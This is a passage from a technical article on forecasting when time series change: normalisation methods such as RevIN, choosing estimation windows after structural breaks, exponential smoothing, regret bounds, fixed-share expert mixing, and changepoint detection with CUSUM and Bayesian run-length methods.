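Starting 65 steps after the change, the window mean is more accurate than the last value. The window mean's slow adjustment adds about 284 units of squared error in total, while the last value adds about one extra unit at every step. The last value is therefore better overall only if jumps of 3 in the mean occur more often than about once every 290 steps.

However, the two treatments differ less than the table suggests when there is a trained linear layer in between. Apart from the constant, both can produce any set of weights that sums to one, and no others, so NLinear can learn to average the window and a linear model with RevIN can learn to repeat the last value. Both would learn to forecast the window mean if trained on the old regime of the step example, and the last value if trained on a random walk. How a frozen model responds to a change therefore depends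 largely on the kind of change in its training data.

In practice, the outcome also depends on the amount of data and on the optimisation. NLinear greatly outperformed a plain linear model on ETTh1, ETTh2 and a series of influenza cases, where the values had clearly shifted between the training and test periods. The plain model did about as well on the Electricity benchmark, which had no obvious shift. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (2025) found that subtracting the last value instead of the mean made forecasts worse on most benchmarks. This is plausible for series with a daily cycle, where the last value depends on the hour at which the window ends.

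Differencing, which econometricians use for the same purpose, is also risky to apply to every series. *Do Stationarity Transformations Actually Improve Time Series Forecasts?* (2026) compared several ways of choosing a transformation for each series. Differencing all of them gave the worst forecasts, and picking the transformation that forecast best on held-out data gave the best.

### What normalisation throws away

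RevIN improves forecasts on average, but its effect varies widely between datasets. Berthelier and colleagues trained PatchTST, a transformer, to forecast the next day from a week of hourly inputs, and tested it on later dates for the same customers or sensors. RevIN, with the training loss computed in normalised units, cut the MSE from 20.6 to 4.9 on electricity use and from 2.3 to 1.5 on solar power, but raised it from 7.0 to 8.1 on road traffic.

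The gain on electricity reflects differences between customers as well as change over time. The standard normalisation in this comparison used one mean and one standard deviation for all customers, large and small, so RevIN also removed these differences. By the study's distance measure, customers differed from one another about eight times as much as the training period differed from the test period.

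The study suggests that RevIN hurt forecasts on traffic because it widened the gap between the training and test distributions, from 0.32 to 0.92 on that measure. But the measure depends on the units of the data. Standard normalisation, which shifts and rescales all values by the same amounts, widened the gap further, to 1.39, yet gave better forecasts. A simpler explanation is that traffic had shifted little, so RevIN discarded useful information about the level without much benefit.

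The study's example of information lost in normalisation is a series with a ceiling. Suppose a server's load rises steadily from 20% to 60% in one window and from 55% to 95% in another. The two windows are identical after normalisation, so the network must give them the same normalised forecast. If it continues the trend for another 40 points, the first forecast ends at 100% and the second at an impossible 135%.

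Levels also matter when several series are tied together, as money and spending are. Chen and Wang warn that neural forecasters can lose the correction towards equilibrium if preprocessing discards the levels it depends on. RevIN discards them by subtracting each series' own mean, which removes the size of the gap from equilibrium. This can hurt forecasts while the relation is stable, but it helps after a location shift, when correcting towards the old equilibrium produces errors like those of the money equation.

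*Non-stationary Transformers* (2022) tries to keep both advantages. It calls the loss of information *over-stationarization*, and argues that normalisation leads transformers to compute nearly the same attention for different series. In an ordinary transformer, the attention weights are

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

where Q and K are matrices computed from the window, d is the number of columns in each, and the softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The paper normalises the window as RevIN does, without α and β, but changes the weights to

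softmax((τQ′K′ᵀ + 1Δᵀ)/√d)

where Q′ and K′ come from the normalised window and 1 is a column of ones. One small network computes the positive number τ from the original window and its standard deviation, and another computes the vector Δ from the window and its mean. Two windows with the same shape at different levels can now receive different attention weights, and the forecast still returns to the window's own level at the end.

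The method cut the MSE of the original transformer by 49%, but normalisation alone can produce most of such a gain. Zhao and colleagues applied this method and RevIN to a transformer called Crossformer. Reintroducing the statistics gave a 4% lower error than RevIN on influenza cases, and the two methods were within 2% of each other on three other datasets. The method is also limited because its networks for τ and Δ learn only from the levels in the training set. After a large shift they have to extrapolate, which is the problem normalisation was meant to remove.

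### Shifts in the inputs first, concept drift second

RevIN does nothing about a changed relation between the normalised past and the normalised future. *Position* (2026), a critique of universal forecasting models, makes this point about changed patterns and sudden shifts. Zhao and colleagues address it with ShifTS, a method presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The information that they think the look-back window lacks includes the future values of other variables. The target might be influenza cases, for example, and the other variables might include the weather. Nobody knows the future weather at the forecast origin, so ShifTS learns to predict the useful part of it:

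1. RevIN normalises the inputs, to deal with covariate shift.
2. During training, the method joins the past and future values of each other variable and cuts them into overlapping slices of length H. It learns a weight for each slice, drops the slices with below-average weights, and adds up the rest. The result, a *surrogate feature*, is meant to contain the patterns that relate to the target in the same way throughout the training period.
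3. The forecaster learns to predict both the target and the surrogate feature from the look-back window.
4. A small network converts the predicted surrogate into a correction to the target forecast, and the last step undoes the normalisation.

The table gives the MSE of Crossformer, which has no normalisation of its own, averaged over four horizons. The column for concept-drift methods shows the best of four general techniques for finding relations that hold across different subsets of the training data.

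| Dataset | No treatment | Best concept-drift method alone | RevIN alone | ShifTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza cases | 3.705 | 2.036 | 0.815 | 0.668 |
| Exchange rates | 0.819 | 0.821 | 0.475 | 0.470 |
| ETTh1 | 0.254 | 0.201 | 0.085 | 0.076 |
| ETTh2 | 0.937 | 0.878 | 0.205 | 0.194 |

RevIN alone accounts for at least 95% of the total improvement on every dataset, which supports handling shifts in the inputs first. The further gain from ShifTS ranges from 1% on exchange rates to 18% on influenza cases. With iTransformer, a newer model that already normalises its inputs, the average gain per dataset is between 5% and 15%. Gains are larger where the future values of the other variables are more closely related to the target. Zhao and colleagues left out the Traffic and Weather benchmarks because those series are nearly stationary, so the averages describe data on which such a method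 can help most.

ShifTS computes its forecast of the surrogate feature from the look-back window, so that forecast cannot contain any information about the future that the window lacks. ShifTS must therefore gain its accuracy by guiding training towards more durable patterns. Its parameters are frozen after training, so if the relation between the surrogate feature and the target changes later, it will lose accuracy like any other frozen model.

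### Systems that pass a tipping point

Some changes come from a system whose laws stay the same while an outside condition changes slowly. Suppose a quantity x changes at the rate p + x − x³, where p is a driving parameter such as temperature or nutrient supply. At p = 0, the system can rest at −1 or at 1. If x starts at −1 and p slowly increases, this resting point rises to −0.79 at p = 0.3 and vanishes at p ≈ 0.385. The system has then passed a *tipping point*, and x moves to about 1.15.

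Consider a model trained only on values of x recorded up to p = 0.3. In its training data, the system returns to a point between −1 and −0.79 after every disturbance. When run forward from there, the model keeps predicting this behaviour however far p moves, because its inputs do not distinguish p = 0.3 from p = 0.4. Adding p to the inputs turns concept drift into covariate shift, since the law that determines the next value of x from x and p never changes. The model must still extrapolate to values of p outside its training data.

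Kong, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Prediction of Critical Transition and System Collapse*, tested whether a network can predict a transition that is absent from its training data. They used a reservoir computer, a recurrent network with fixed random connections in which training adjusts only the output weights, and gave it an extra input for the driving parameter. One of their simulated systems was a food chain of three species whose populations fluctuate chaotically until a change in the environment leads to a collapse. They trained the network on data from several parameter values, all from before the transition, and then ran it with the parameter moved beyond those values. It accurately predicted the parameter value at which the transition would occur. Past the transition, such a system can keep fluctuating as before for some time and then collapse, and the network also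 predicted the average length of this phase.

Chaotic fluctuations probably make the extrapolation easier because they carry the system through a wide range of states during training. In the example with x, the training data cover only a narrow band around the resting point and contain little information about how the system behaves near −0.58, where that point disappears. The approach also requires knowing which parameter is driving the change, measuring it, and having data from several of its values.

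## How much of the past to learn from

A modeller who refits the model at every forecast origin has to decide which data to leave out. As the step example showed, old observations bias the estimate after a change, but dropping them raises the estimate's variance. The best compromise depends on how large the change was, how long ago it happened and how noisy the data are.

### The best window after one known change

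Suppose that the noise has a constant standard deviation of 1 and that the mean moved by d, n observations ago. A forecaster averages the n new observations and k old ones, so the share of old data is s = k/(n + k). The average is then off by s·d on average, and its variance is 1/(n + k), which equals (1 − s)/n. The expected squared error of the next forecast is

1 + s²d² + (1 − s)/n

where the 1 comes from the noise in the next observation. As s rises from zero, the variance falls in a straight line, while the squared bias hardly grows at first. Some old data can therefore help. The derivative with respect to s is 2sd² − 1/n, which is zero at

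s = 1/(2nd²)

If this is at least 1, using the whole history is best. The table gives the part of the error due to estimation (squared bias plus variance) for an old regime of 100 observations.

| Size of the change (d) | New observations (n) | Best share of old data | Error, new data only | Error, best share | Error, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.216 |
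| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 7.4 |

With a change of half a standard deviation and ten new observations, the best window adds two or three old ones. With only two new observations, it includes all the old ones. In the step example, d = 3 and the best number of old observations is a small fraction of one, so in practice the forecaster should drop all the old data immediately. In general, adding one old observation improves the average only if d² is less than 1 + 1/n.

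The gain from choosing the share well is often small. In the first row it is 0.01, about 1% of the total squared error, whereas using all the data increases the error by more than ten times that amount.

A simpler choice is between all the data and only the new data. With m old and n new observations, using all the data is better if the change d satisfies d² < 1/n + 1/m. For m = 100 and n = 10, this means a change of less than 0.33. Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting*, express this threshold as one standard deviation of the forecast distribution. They find that it rises to as much as three standard deviations when the date of the change is unknown, because an error in the date makes the estimate from recent data worse. In the example, a forecaster who does not know the date might do best to ignore a change of almost 1.

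A standard break test checks for any change in the parameters, so it can flag changes that a forecaster should ignore. Boot and Pick instead test whether the change is large enough to matter for the forecast. When the break date is known, the 5% critical value for their test is 7.00, compared with 3.84 for the usual test. Across a large set of US macroeconomic and financial series, their test found breaks two to three times less often than a standard test. Forecasts that adjusted only for these breaks had a lower average squared error than forecasts that adjusted for every break the standard test found.

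### Regressions and changes in the noise

The formula for the best share is a special case of a result for regressions by Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. They proved that the best share of old data is higher when the coefficients changed little, when few observations have arrived since the break, and when the noise became stronger at the break, because the old observations are then less noisy than the new ones. In the example with d = 0.5 and n = 10, the best share rises from 0.2 to 0.25 if the old noise had half the variance of the new noise, and drops to zero if it had twice the variance.

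Their second proposition averages over the possible values of the inputs. Under it, old data are also more useful when the inputs vary little compared with the noise, because the new observations then contain little information about the coefficients.

Both propositions assume that the inputs are unrelated to the noise at every date. This excludes models that use past outcomes as inputs, which are most of the forecasting models in this field. For those models, Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, found that the value of old data also depends on the direction of the change. Least squares tends to underestimate how persistent a series is when the sample is short. If persistence fell at the break, the older, more persistent data pull the estimate up, which can cancel some of this bias as well as reduce the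 variance.

### Choosing a window when the date is unknown

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) compare five methods for the realistic case in which nobody knows the date or the size of the break:

1. Estimate the date of the last break and use only the data after it.
2. Estimate the date, the size and the change in noise, and put these estimates into the formula for the best share.
3. Hold back the most recent observations, forecast them with windows that start at different dates, and choose the window with the smallest squared error. This is cross-validation.
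4. Average the forecasts from all these windows, with weights inversely proportional to their squared errors on the held-back data.
5. Average the forecasts from all the windows with equal weights.

The last three methods can work with or without an estimated break date. The tests used simulated series of 100 and 200 observations, in which one variable depends on its own previous value and on the previous value of a second variable. The table gives each method's squared error for 100 observations, as a fraction of the error from using all the data. The coefficient on the second variable rises from 1 to 1.5 in the small change and from 1 to 2 in the large one.

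| Method | No change | Small change at step 50 | Large change at step 50 | Large change at step 75 | Noise four times as strong from step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data after the estimated break | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Estimated best share | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 1.10 |
| Cross-validation, no date | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| Weighted average, no date | 1.01 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 1.02 |
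| Equal average, no date | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.04 |

When nothing changed, the methods raised the error by at most 3%. After a large change, using only the data since the estimated break more than halved the error. After a small change, the methods that ignored the break date did slightly better than those that estimated it. Using the estimated best share was never much better than dropping the old data and was usually slightly worse. This fits the calculation above, in which the right share brought only a small gain. An error in the estimated size of the break can easily cancel that gain.

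Cross-validation did worse when the change came late because the experiment held back 25 of the 100 observations and required at least ten for fitting, so no window could start after step 65. Every candidate window therefore included some data from before the change at step 75.

The long-run means stayed constant in these simulations, so there was no location shift, but using all the data still doubled the error after the large change.

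Other parameters drift instead of jumping, so no date separates good data from bad. Suppose the mean climbs by 0.1 per step, as in the gradual version of the step example. The average of the last R observations lags behind the next value by 0.1(R + 1)/2 and has a variance of 1/R. The error, which is the squared lag plus the variance, is smallest at R = 6, even if the record is much longer.

Inoue and colleagues (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, study smooth drift of this kind in regressions that may include past outcomes. They prove that if the parameters follow a fixed smooth curve over the whole record, of length T, the best window length R grows in proportion to T^(2/3). The parameters move by an amount proportional to R/T within a window, so the squared bias is proportional to (R/T)². The variance is proportional to 1/R,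 and the two balance when R³ is proportional to T². A record eight times as long therefore needs a window only four times as long.

The theorem does not give the constant of proportionality. Inoue and colleagues therefore estimate the current parameters with a regression that allows a linear trend in each coefficient. They then choose the window whose forecast comes closest to the forecast from those estimates. In tests on US data, their method tended to improve on conventional window choices, more so for output growth than for inflation.

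### Exponential smoothing

A window gives each observation either full weight or none. Exponential smoothing lets the weight shrink gradually with age. After each observation, the forecaster moves its estimate of the level a fixed fraction w of the way towards it:

new level = old level + w × (observation − old level)

With w = 0.2, the latest observation has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16 and the one before that 0.128. Each step multiplies the weights of older observations by 1 − w, here 0.8, which is called the *forgetting factor*.

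In the step example, the estimated level starts near 0 and closes a fifth of the remaining gap at each step, so the bias after n new observations is 3 × 0.8ⁿ. It falls to 0.98 after five observations and 0.32 after ten. The variance of the estimated level settles at w/(2 − w), about 0.11 for w = 0.2. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, point out that this variance never disappears, however long the record becomes. A variance of 0.11 is also that of a mean of nine observations, so the next table includes a nine-observation window. The entries are expected squared errors of the next forecast.

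| Observations since the change | All data | Last nine | w = 0.05 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 8.4 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Smoothing with w = 0.2 recovers faster at first than the window with the same variance, because it puts more weight on the newest observations. The window catches up by the time it contains no data from before the change.

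The best weight depends on how often the series changes. If the mean jumps by 3 every 100 steps, a weight of about 0.26 gives the smallest average error. If it jumps every 1,000 steps, the best weight is about 0.09. In a related model, where the level drifts at random, the Kalman filter calculates the weight from the variances of the drift and the noise.

### Averaging over many windows

Pesaran and Pick studied forecasts averaged with equal weights across windows of many lengths, a method that doesn't require choosing break dates or forgetting factors. A forecast is biased if its window includes data from before a break, but shorter windows produce less bias or none. They proved that, after a single break in the mean, the average is less biased than the forecast from the longest window alone.

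Exact calculations for a record of 100 observations compare the squared error from using the whole record with the error from averaging forecasts over windows of different lengths, the shortest containing five observations. If the mean had not changed, averaging raised the error by 0.008, in units of the noise variance. If the mean had moved by one standard deviation 20 steps earlier, averaging lowered the error from about 1.65 to 1.27. A forecaster who knew when the mean moved could have reached 1.05 by using only the 20 new observations.

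Averaging also had a lower squared error than estimating the break date, by 0.11 to 0.16, in simulations with breaks of up to 0.75 standard deviations. For breaks of a full standard deviation, using the data after the estimated break was better. Averaging does poorly after large breaks because most of the windows still contain mainly old data. Ten steps after the change in the step example, the average over all windows of at least five observations has an expected squared error of about 5.7, compared with 8.4 for the full history and 1.1 for the ten new observations alone.

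Whether exponential smoothing did better depended on the forgetting factor. With a factor of 0.95, it was better for large breaks and worse for small ones, and with 0.99 it was the other way round.

Pesaran and Pick also forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 stock market indices, with data up to November 2008. Averaging over windows had the lowest root mean squared error, 3.2% below that of forecasts based on data after the last estimated break. Its error was only 0.2% below that of forecasts using all the data, a difference that was not statistically significant for any of the 20 markets. Weekly returns are so noisy that this test is weak evidence about which method follows change best. It is better evidence of the harm of acting on breaks that may not be real.

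### Regret against the best fixed forecast

The calculations so far rest on a model of the change, such as a single jump with normal noise. Research on online learning instead looks for guarantees that hold for any sequence of data. At each step t, a method chooses a value x_t, such as a forecast or a set of model parameters, and then observes a loss f_t(x_t), such as a squared error. *Static regret* is the method's total loss minus that of the best single value in hindsight:

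Σ f_t(x_t) − min_x Σ f_t(x)

If a method's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed choice by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the method does as well per step in the long run as that choice. But when the data change, the best fixed choice may itself be poor. Over 200 steps of the step example, half in each regime, the best constant forecast is about 1.5. It is off by about 1.5 from the mean of each regime and has a total squared error of about 649. The table compares four methods with that constant and with the true mean of each regime, which has a total squared error of 200.

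| Method | Expected total squared error | Regret against the best constant | Regret against the true means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all data so far | 659 | 10 | 459 |
| Mean frozen after step 100 | 1,106 | 457 | 906 |
| Last value | 408 | −241 | 208 |
| Smoothing, w = 0.2 | 247 | −402 | 47 |

The mean of all data has a static regret of only 10, or 0.05 per step, although its average squared error in the second regime is about 5.5 when 1 is achievable. It does almost as well as the best constant overall because its good forecasts in the first 100 steps offset its bad ones in the next 100, while the constant's forecasts are mediocre throughout. A guarantee of low static regret therefore does not rule out a long run of bad forecasts after a change.

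One remedy is to judge each stretch of time separately. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) defines *adaptive regret* as the largest static regret over any interval up to a chosen length. Over steps 101 to 200, the mean of all data has a regret of about 455, since its good forecasts before the change no longer offset the bad ones after it.

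### Dynamic regret and path length

The last column of the table is an example of *dynamic regret*, the total loss minus that of a sequence of comparison values u₁, …, u_T that may change at every step:

Σ f_t(x_t) − Σ f_t(u_t)

No method can have low dynamic regret against every possible sequence, since one of them matches the outcomes exactly, noise included. The guarantees therefore depend on how much the comparison sequence moves. The usual measure is its *path length*, the sum of the distances between successive values:

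P = Σ ‖u_{t+1} − u_t‖

The true means in the step example have a path length of 3. A gradual climb from 0 to 3 has the same path length, so path length does not distinguish abrupt from gradual change.

The standard method is online gradient descent, which moves the current value a small step against the gradient of the latest loss. For a constant forecast with squared error, the updated forecast is x + 2η(y − x), where x is the current forecast, η the step size and y the observation. This is exponential smoothing with w = 2η. According to *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020), Zinkevich introduced dynamic regret in 2003 and showed that gradient descent with a constant step size keeps it to order √T·(1 + P). Zhang and colleagues later proved that no method can guarantee a lower order than √(T(1 + P)) on every sequence, and gave a method, Ader, that achieves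 this order.

The choice of step size matters when changes are frequent. *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook, shows that a constant step size set without knowing the path length P guarantees vanishing regret per step only if P grows more slowly than √T, where T is the number of steps. A step size tuned to P extends this guarantee to any P that grows more slowly than T. Nobody knows P in advance, so Ader runs several copies of gradient descent with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that have done well. If jumps of the same size keep arriving at a constant rate, P is proportional to T, and even the best guarantee allows a lasting excess error.

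The guarantees are loose for short series. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) gives a version with explicit constants. With the step size that minimises it, the bound is DG√(5(1 + P)T), where D is the width of the allowed range and G is the largest possible gradient. If observations in the step example stay between −3 and 6, D is 9 and G is 18, so the bound for 200 steps is about 10,200, while the actual regret of smoothing with w = 0.2 is 47. The step size that minimises the bound is still sensible, because it corresponds to a smoothing weight of 0.32, not far from the 0.26 that suits a jump every 100 steps.

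A bound based on the sum of squared distances would be smaller for slow drift than for a sudden change, since that sum is 0.3 for a climb in 30 steps of 0.1 and 9 for a single jump of 3. *An Equivalence Between Static and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2024) proves that such a guarantee is impossible in general. *Improved Analysis for Dynamic Regret of Strongly Convex and Smooth Functions* (2020) restates one that holds for a class of losses that includes the squared error of a constant forecast. However, that bound compares the method with the best value at each step, which for a noisy series is the observation itself. In the step example, those values have a path length of about 226, almost all of it noise, so the bound reflects the noise much more than the change in the mean.

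### Fixed share: switching between short and long memory

A forecaster can also run several methods side by side and shift weight between them. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced an algorithm for this called *fixed share*. Suppose that the three methods are the last value (short memory), exponential smoothing with w = 0.2 (medium) and the mean of all data (long). The steps, as Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, set them out, are:

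1. Start with equal weights, here 1/3 each.
2. Forecast the weighted average of the methods' forecasts.
3. When the outcome arrives, multiply each method's weight by e^(−ηL), where L is its loss and η is a learning rate, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Take a fraction α of all the weight and divide it equally. Each new weight is (1 − α) times the old one, plus α/3.
5. Return to step 2.

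Step 4 keeps every weight above α/3. Without this minimum, a method that has done badly for a long time can lose so much weight that it takes many steps to recover. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) notes that α = 0 turns the algorithm into ordinary Bayesian averaging, and α = 1 turns it into a mixture with fixed weights.

The following example uses squared error with η = 0.5 and α = 0.01. All three forecasts are 0 just before the change, and the weights are 0.01 for the last value, 0.09 for smoothing and 0.90 for the mean.

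| Step | Outcome | Forecasts (short, medium, long) | Weights (short, medium, long) | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 3.2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.01, 0.09, 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 102 | 2.8 | 3.20, 0.64, 0.03 | 0.01, 0.09, 0.89 | 0.13 |
| 103 | 3.1 | 2.80, 1.07, 0.06 | 0.30, 0.22, 0.48 | 1.11 |
| 104 | 2.9 | 3.10, 1.48, 0.09 | 0.89, 0.09, 0.02 | 2.90 |

The outcome at step 101 does not affect the weights, because all three methods missed it by the same amount. Step 102 gives the first evidence favouring the last-value method, and by step 104 the combined forecast is close to the new mean. If 3.2 had been an outlier, the combined forecast for step 102 would still have been only 0.13, and the last-value method would have lost most of its small weight right after that step. As the new regime continues, the weight moves to smoothing, whose forecasts are less noisy.

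With α = 0, the last-value forecast would typically have a weight of around 10⁻²¹ after 100 stable steps. If the only alternative were the mean of all data, the last-value forecast would need about 15 observations of the new regime to overtake it.

Herbster and Warmuth proved that the algorithm does nearly as well as the best way of cutting the series into segments and choosing one method for each. With N methods, k switches and T steps, the extra loss is at most of order k log N + k log(T/k). For *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the outcome, Bousquet and Warmuth's version of the bound has explicit constants:

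(k + 1) ln N + k ln(1/α) + (T − k − 1) ln(1/(1 − α))

For three methods, one switch, 200 steps and α = 0.01, this bound is 8.8 in total, or 0.04 per step, whatever the data. It applies to the example above if each method forecasts a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, because the log loss is then half the squared error plus a constant. The guarantee is for the combined distribution.

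For squared error itself, the corresponding guarantee requires bounded outcomes and a much smaller learning rate. Bousquet and Warmuth use a learning rate of 0.5 for outcomes scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which is equivalent to 1/162 for unscaled outcomes between −3 and 6. At that rate, an error of 3 lowers a method's weight by only about 5%, compared with 99% in the example. A forecaster who wants quick recovery has to choose a rate based on the actual noise, and loses the guarantee for arbitrary data.

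When regimes recur, the extra loss from switching between methods can be reduced further. Bousquet and Warmuth changed step 4 to divide the shared weight among the methods according to a mixture of all past weights, so a method that did well in an earlier regime regains its weight faster when that regime returns. The extra loss from each switch then depends mainly on how many methods are ever best, even if many more are available.

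Fixed share changes the weights of the methods but not what each of them has learned. In the step example, the mean of all data is still 1.5 too low after 100 steps of the new regime, so the algorithm can't return to it even though a long memory would again be best. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (Koolen and van Erven, 2010) compared methods that learn from the whole record with fresh copies that learn only from their own segment. The artificial data consisted of ten segments of 100 outcomes, rising at one of two rates. The methods that learned from the whole record had a total loss so much larger that it had to be plotted on a logarithmic scale.

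Starting a fresh copy of each method at every step would provide a version trained on every possible length of recent history, but the number of copies grows with the length of the series and the computing time with its square. Koolen and van Erven showed how to avoid most of this computation for hidden Markov models, which assume that the data depend on an unobserved state that changes at random. If the mean of a series stays constant between jumps, the copies differ only in their starting dates, so weighting them amounts to estimating when the last jump happened.

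## Estimating when the last change happened

Methods for dating the last change grew out of the older problem of deciding whether a change has happened at all. This problem first came up in factories, where inspectors had to notice quickly when a machine went out of adjustment. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces the first algorithm to Walter Shewhart, whose rule raises an alarm as soon as one measurement falls outside preset limits. The rule ignores all earlier measurements, which makes it slow to detect small changes. With limits three standard deviations either side of the mean, it needs two observations on average to detect a shift of three standard deviations, but about 155 for a shift of half a standard deviation.

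### Accumulating evidence

The statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or *CUSUM*, in 1954. It adds up evidence from successive observations. Let f₀(x) be the probability density of an observation before the change and f₁(x) the density after it. The logarithm of f₁(x)/f₀(x) is positive if the observation fits the new regime better and negative if it fits the old one better. After each observation, the sum W becomes

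Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log[f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)])

and the alarm goes off when W exceeds a threshold. The zero floor stops a long quiet stretch from building up a deficit that later evidence would have to work off.

In the step example, the log ratio is 3x − 4.5, which averages −4.5 before the change and +4.5 after it. The sum therefore keeps falling back to zero until the change. Suppose the threshold is 6.9 and the first two observations of the new regime are 3.2 and 2.8. The sum rises to 5.1 and then to 9.0, triggering the alarm at step 102. If the second observation had been 0, the sum would have dropped to 0.6. CUSUM also estimates when the change happened, because the new regime most likely began just after the sum was last at zero.

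A lower threshold detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. The *detection delay* is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. The false-alarm rate is usually given as its inverse, the average number of steps before an alarm when nothing changes. A threshold of log γ guarantees that this average is at least γ, so a threshold of about 6.9 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 steps.

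Gary Lorden worked out how the two are linked in 1971. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, report that much of Lorden's early work on changepoints grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. When false alarms are rare, no method can have a worst-case average delay much below

log γ / I

where I is the average log ratio after the change, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For normal noise with standard deviation 1 and a shift of d, I equals d²/2. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the bound to finding the point where a language model's output becomes false, gives the intuition. Each observation after the change supplies I units of evidence on average, and the tolerated false-alarm rate demands log γ units before stopping. Lorden showed that CUSUM reaches the bound in the limit, and George Moustakides later proved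 that it has the smallest worst-case delay for every γ.

The formula is exact only in the limit, and for ordinary false-alarm rates it can be far off. With d = 0.5 and γ = 1,000 it gives 55 observations, whereas a standard approximation puts CUSUM's actual delay at about 31. The formula is more reliable for predicting how the delay grows with γ. In Halme and Koivunen's simulations of a shift of this size, the delay rose linearly with log γ, at the slope 1/I that the theory predicts. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 18 observations to the delay when d = 0.5, but only about half an observation when d = 3.

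A forecaster can compare false alarms with delays in detecting a real change by the squared error each adds. After a false alarm at step 100 of the step example, restarting the mean from a single observation adds about 4.5 units of squared error over the next 100 steps, and more if that observation is one of the unusual values that set off the alarm. Missing the real change adds about 9 units at every step, so the forecaster should accept a false alarm to save one step of delay. For a shift of half a standard deviation, each step of delay adds only 0.25 units, so one false alarm adds as much error as 18 steps of delay. This is another reason why Boot and Pick's forecasts improved when they acted only on the larger breaks.

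CUSUM requires the size of the change in advance. If the mean moved to 1 instead of 3, the log ratio 3x − 4.5 would average −1.5 after the change, and only a chance run of high values would set off the alarm. Designing the test for a shift of 0.5 avoids this, but detecting a shift of 3 then takes about five observations instead of two.

### Run lengths

In the 1960s Albert Shiryaev treated the date of the change as random, with a fixed chance of a change at each step. Shiryaev's test computes the probability that the change has already happened and raises an alarm when that probability passes a threshold. Halme and Koivunen compared the test with CUSUM, setting every threshold so that false alarms came 1,000 steps apart on average. CUSUM had the smallest worst-case delay, which occurs when the change comes at the start, but Shiryaev's test was quicker for many later changes.

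Changes can come repeatedly, nobody knows the new level beforehand, and a forecaster has to make predictions even when unsure whether anything has changed. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) handles these problems by tracking the *run length*, the number of steps since the last changepoint. The method assigns a probability to every possible run length and updates these probabilities after each observation.

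The estimate requires a model for the data within a regime, with a prior distribution for the model's parameters, such as the mean. It also requires the *hazard rate* H, the probability that a regime ends at a given age if it has lasted that long. If regimes end at random and last λ steps on average, the hazard is 1/λ at every age. For a machine part that wears out, the hazard would rise with age.

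Let w(r) be the current probability of run length r. When a new observation x arrives, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. For each r, compute π(r), the probability density that a model fitted to the last r observations gave to x.
2. Compute the *growth probabilities*, for the case in which the regime continues. The unscaled weight of run length r + 1 is w(r) · π(r) · (1 − H).
3. Compute the *changepoint probability*, for the case in which the regime ends here. The unscaled weight of run length 0 is the sum of w(r) · π(r) · H over all r.
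4. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they sum to one.
5. Add x to the data summary for each run length. For a normal distribution with known noise, the summary consists of a count and a sum.
6. Forecast the next value by averaging the forecasts for all the run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

This is exact Bayesian inference if the assumptions hold. It gives every possible starting date its correct weight, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose a window length or declare a change.

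In Adams and MacKay's convention, a run length of 0 means that the regime ended just after the latest observation. That observation contains no information about whether the regime then ended, so with a constant hazard, the probability of run length 0 always equals the hazard. A plot of this probability is a flat line and can't be used to find changes. The evidence for a change appears one step later, in the probability of run length 1.

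Each new observation adds one more possible run length, so the computation per step grows in proportion to the length of the record. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding run lengths whose total probability falls below a threshold such as 1 in 10,000. The average computation per step then depends on the typical length of a regime instead of the length of the record.

### One unusual value, then a second

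Suppose the hazard is 1/100 and the mean of a new regime has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The first 100 observations average 0. For simplicity, suppose also that at step 100 the old regime either continues (99%) or has just ended (1%). The next observation is 3.

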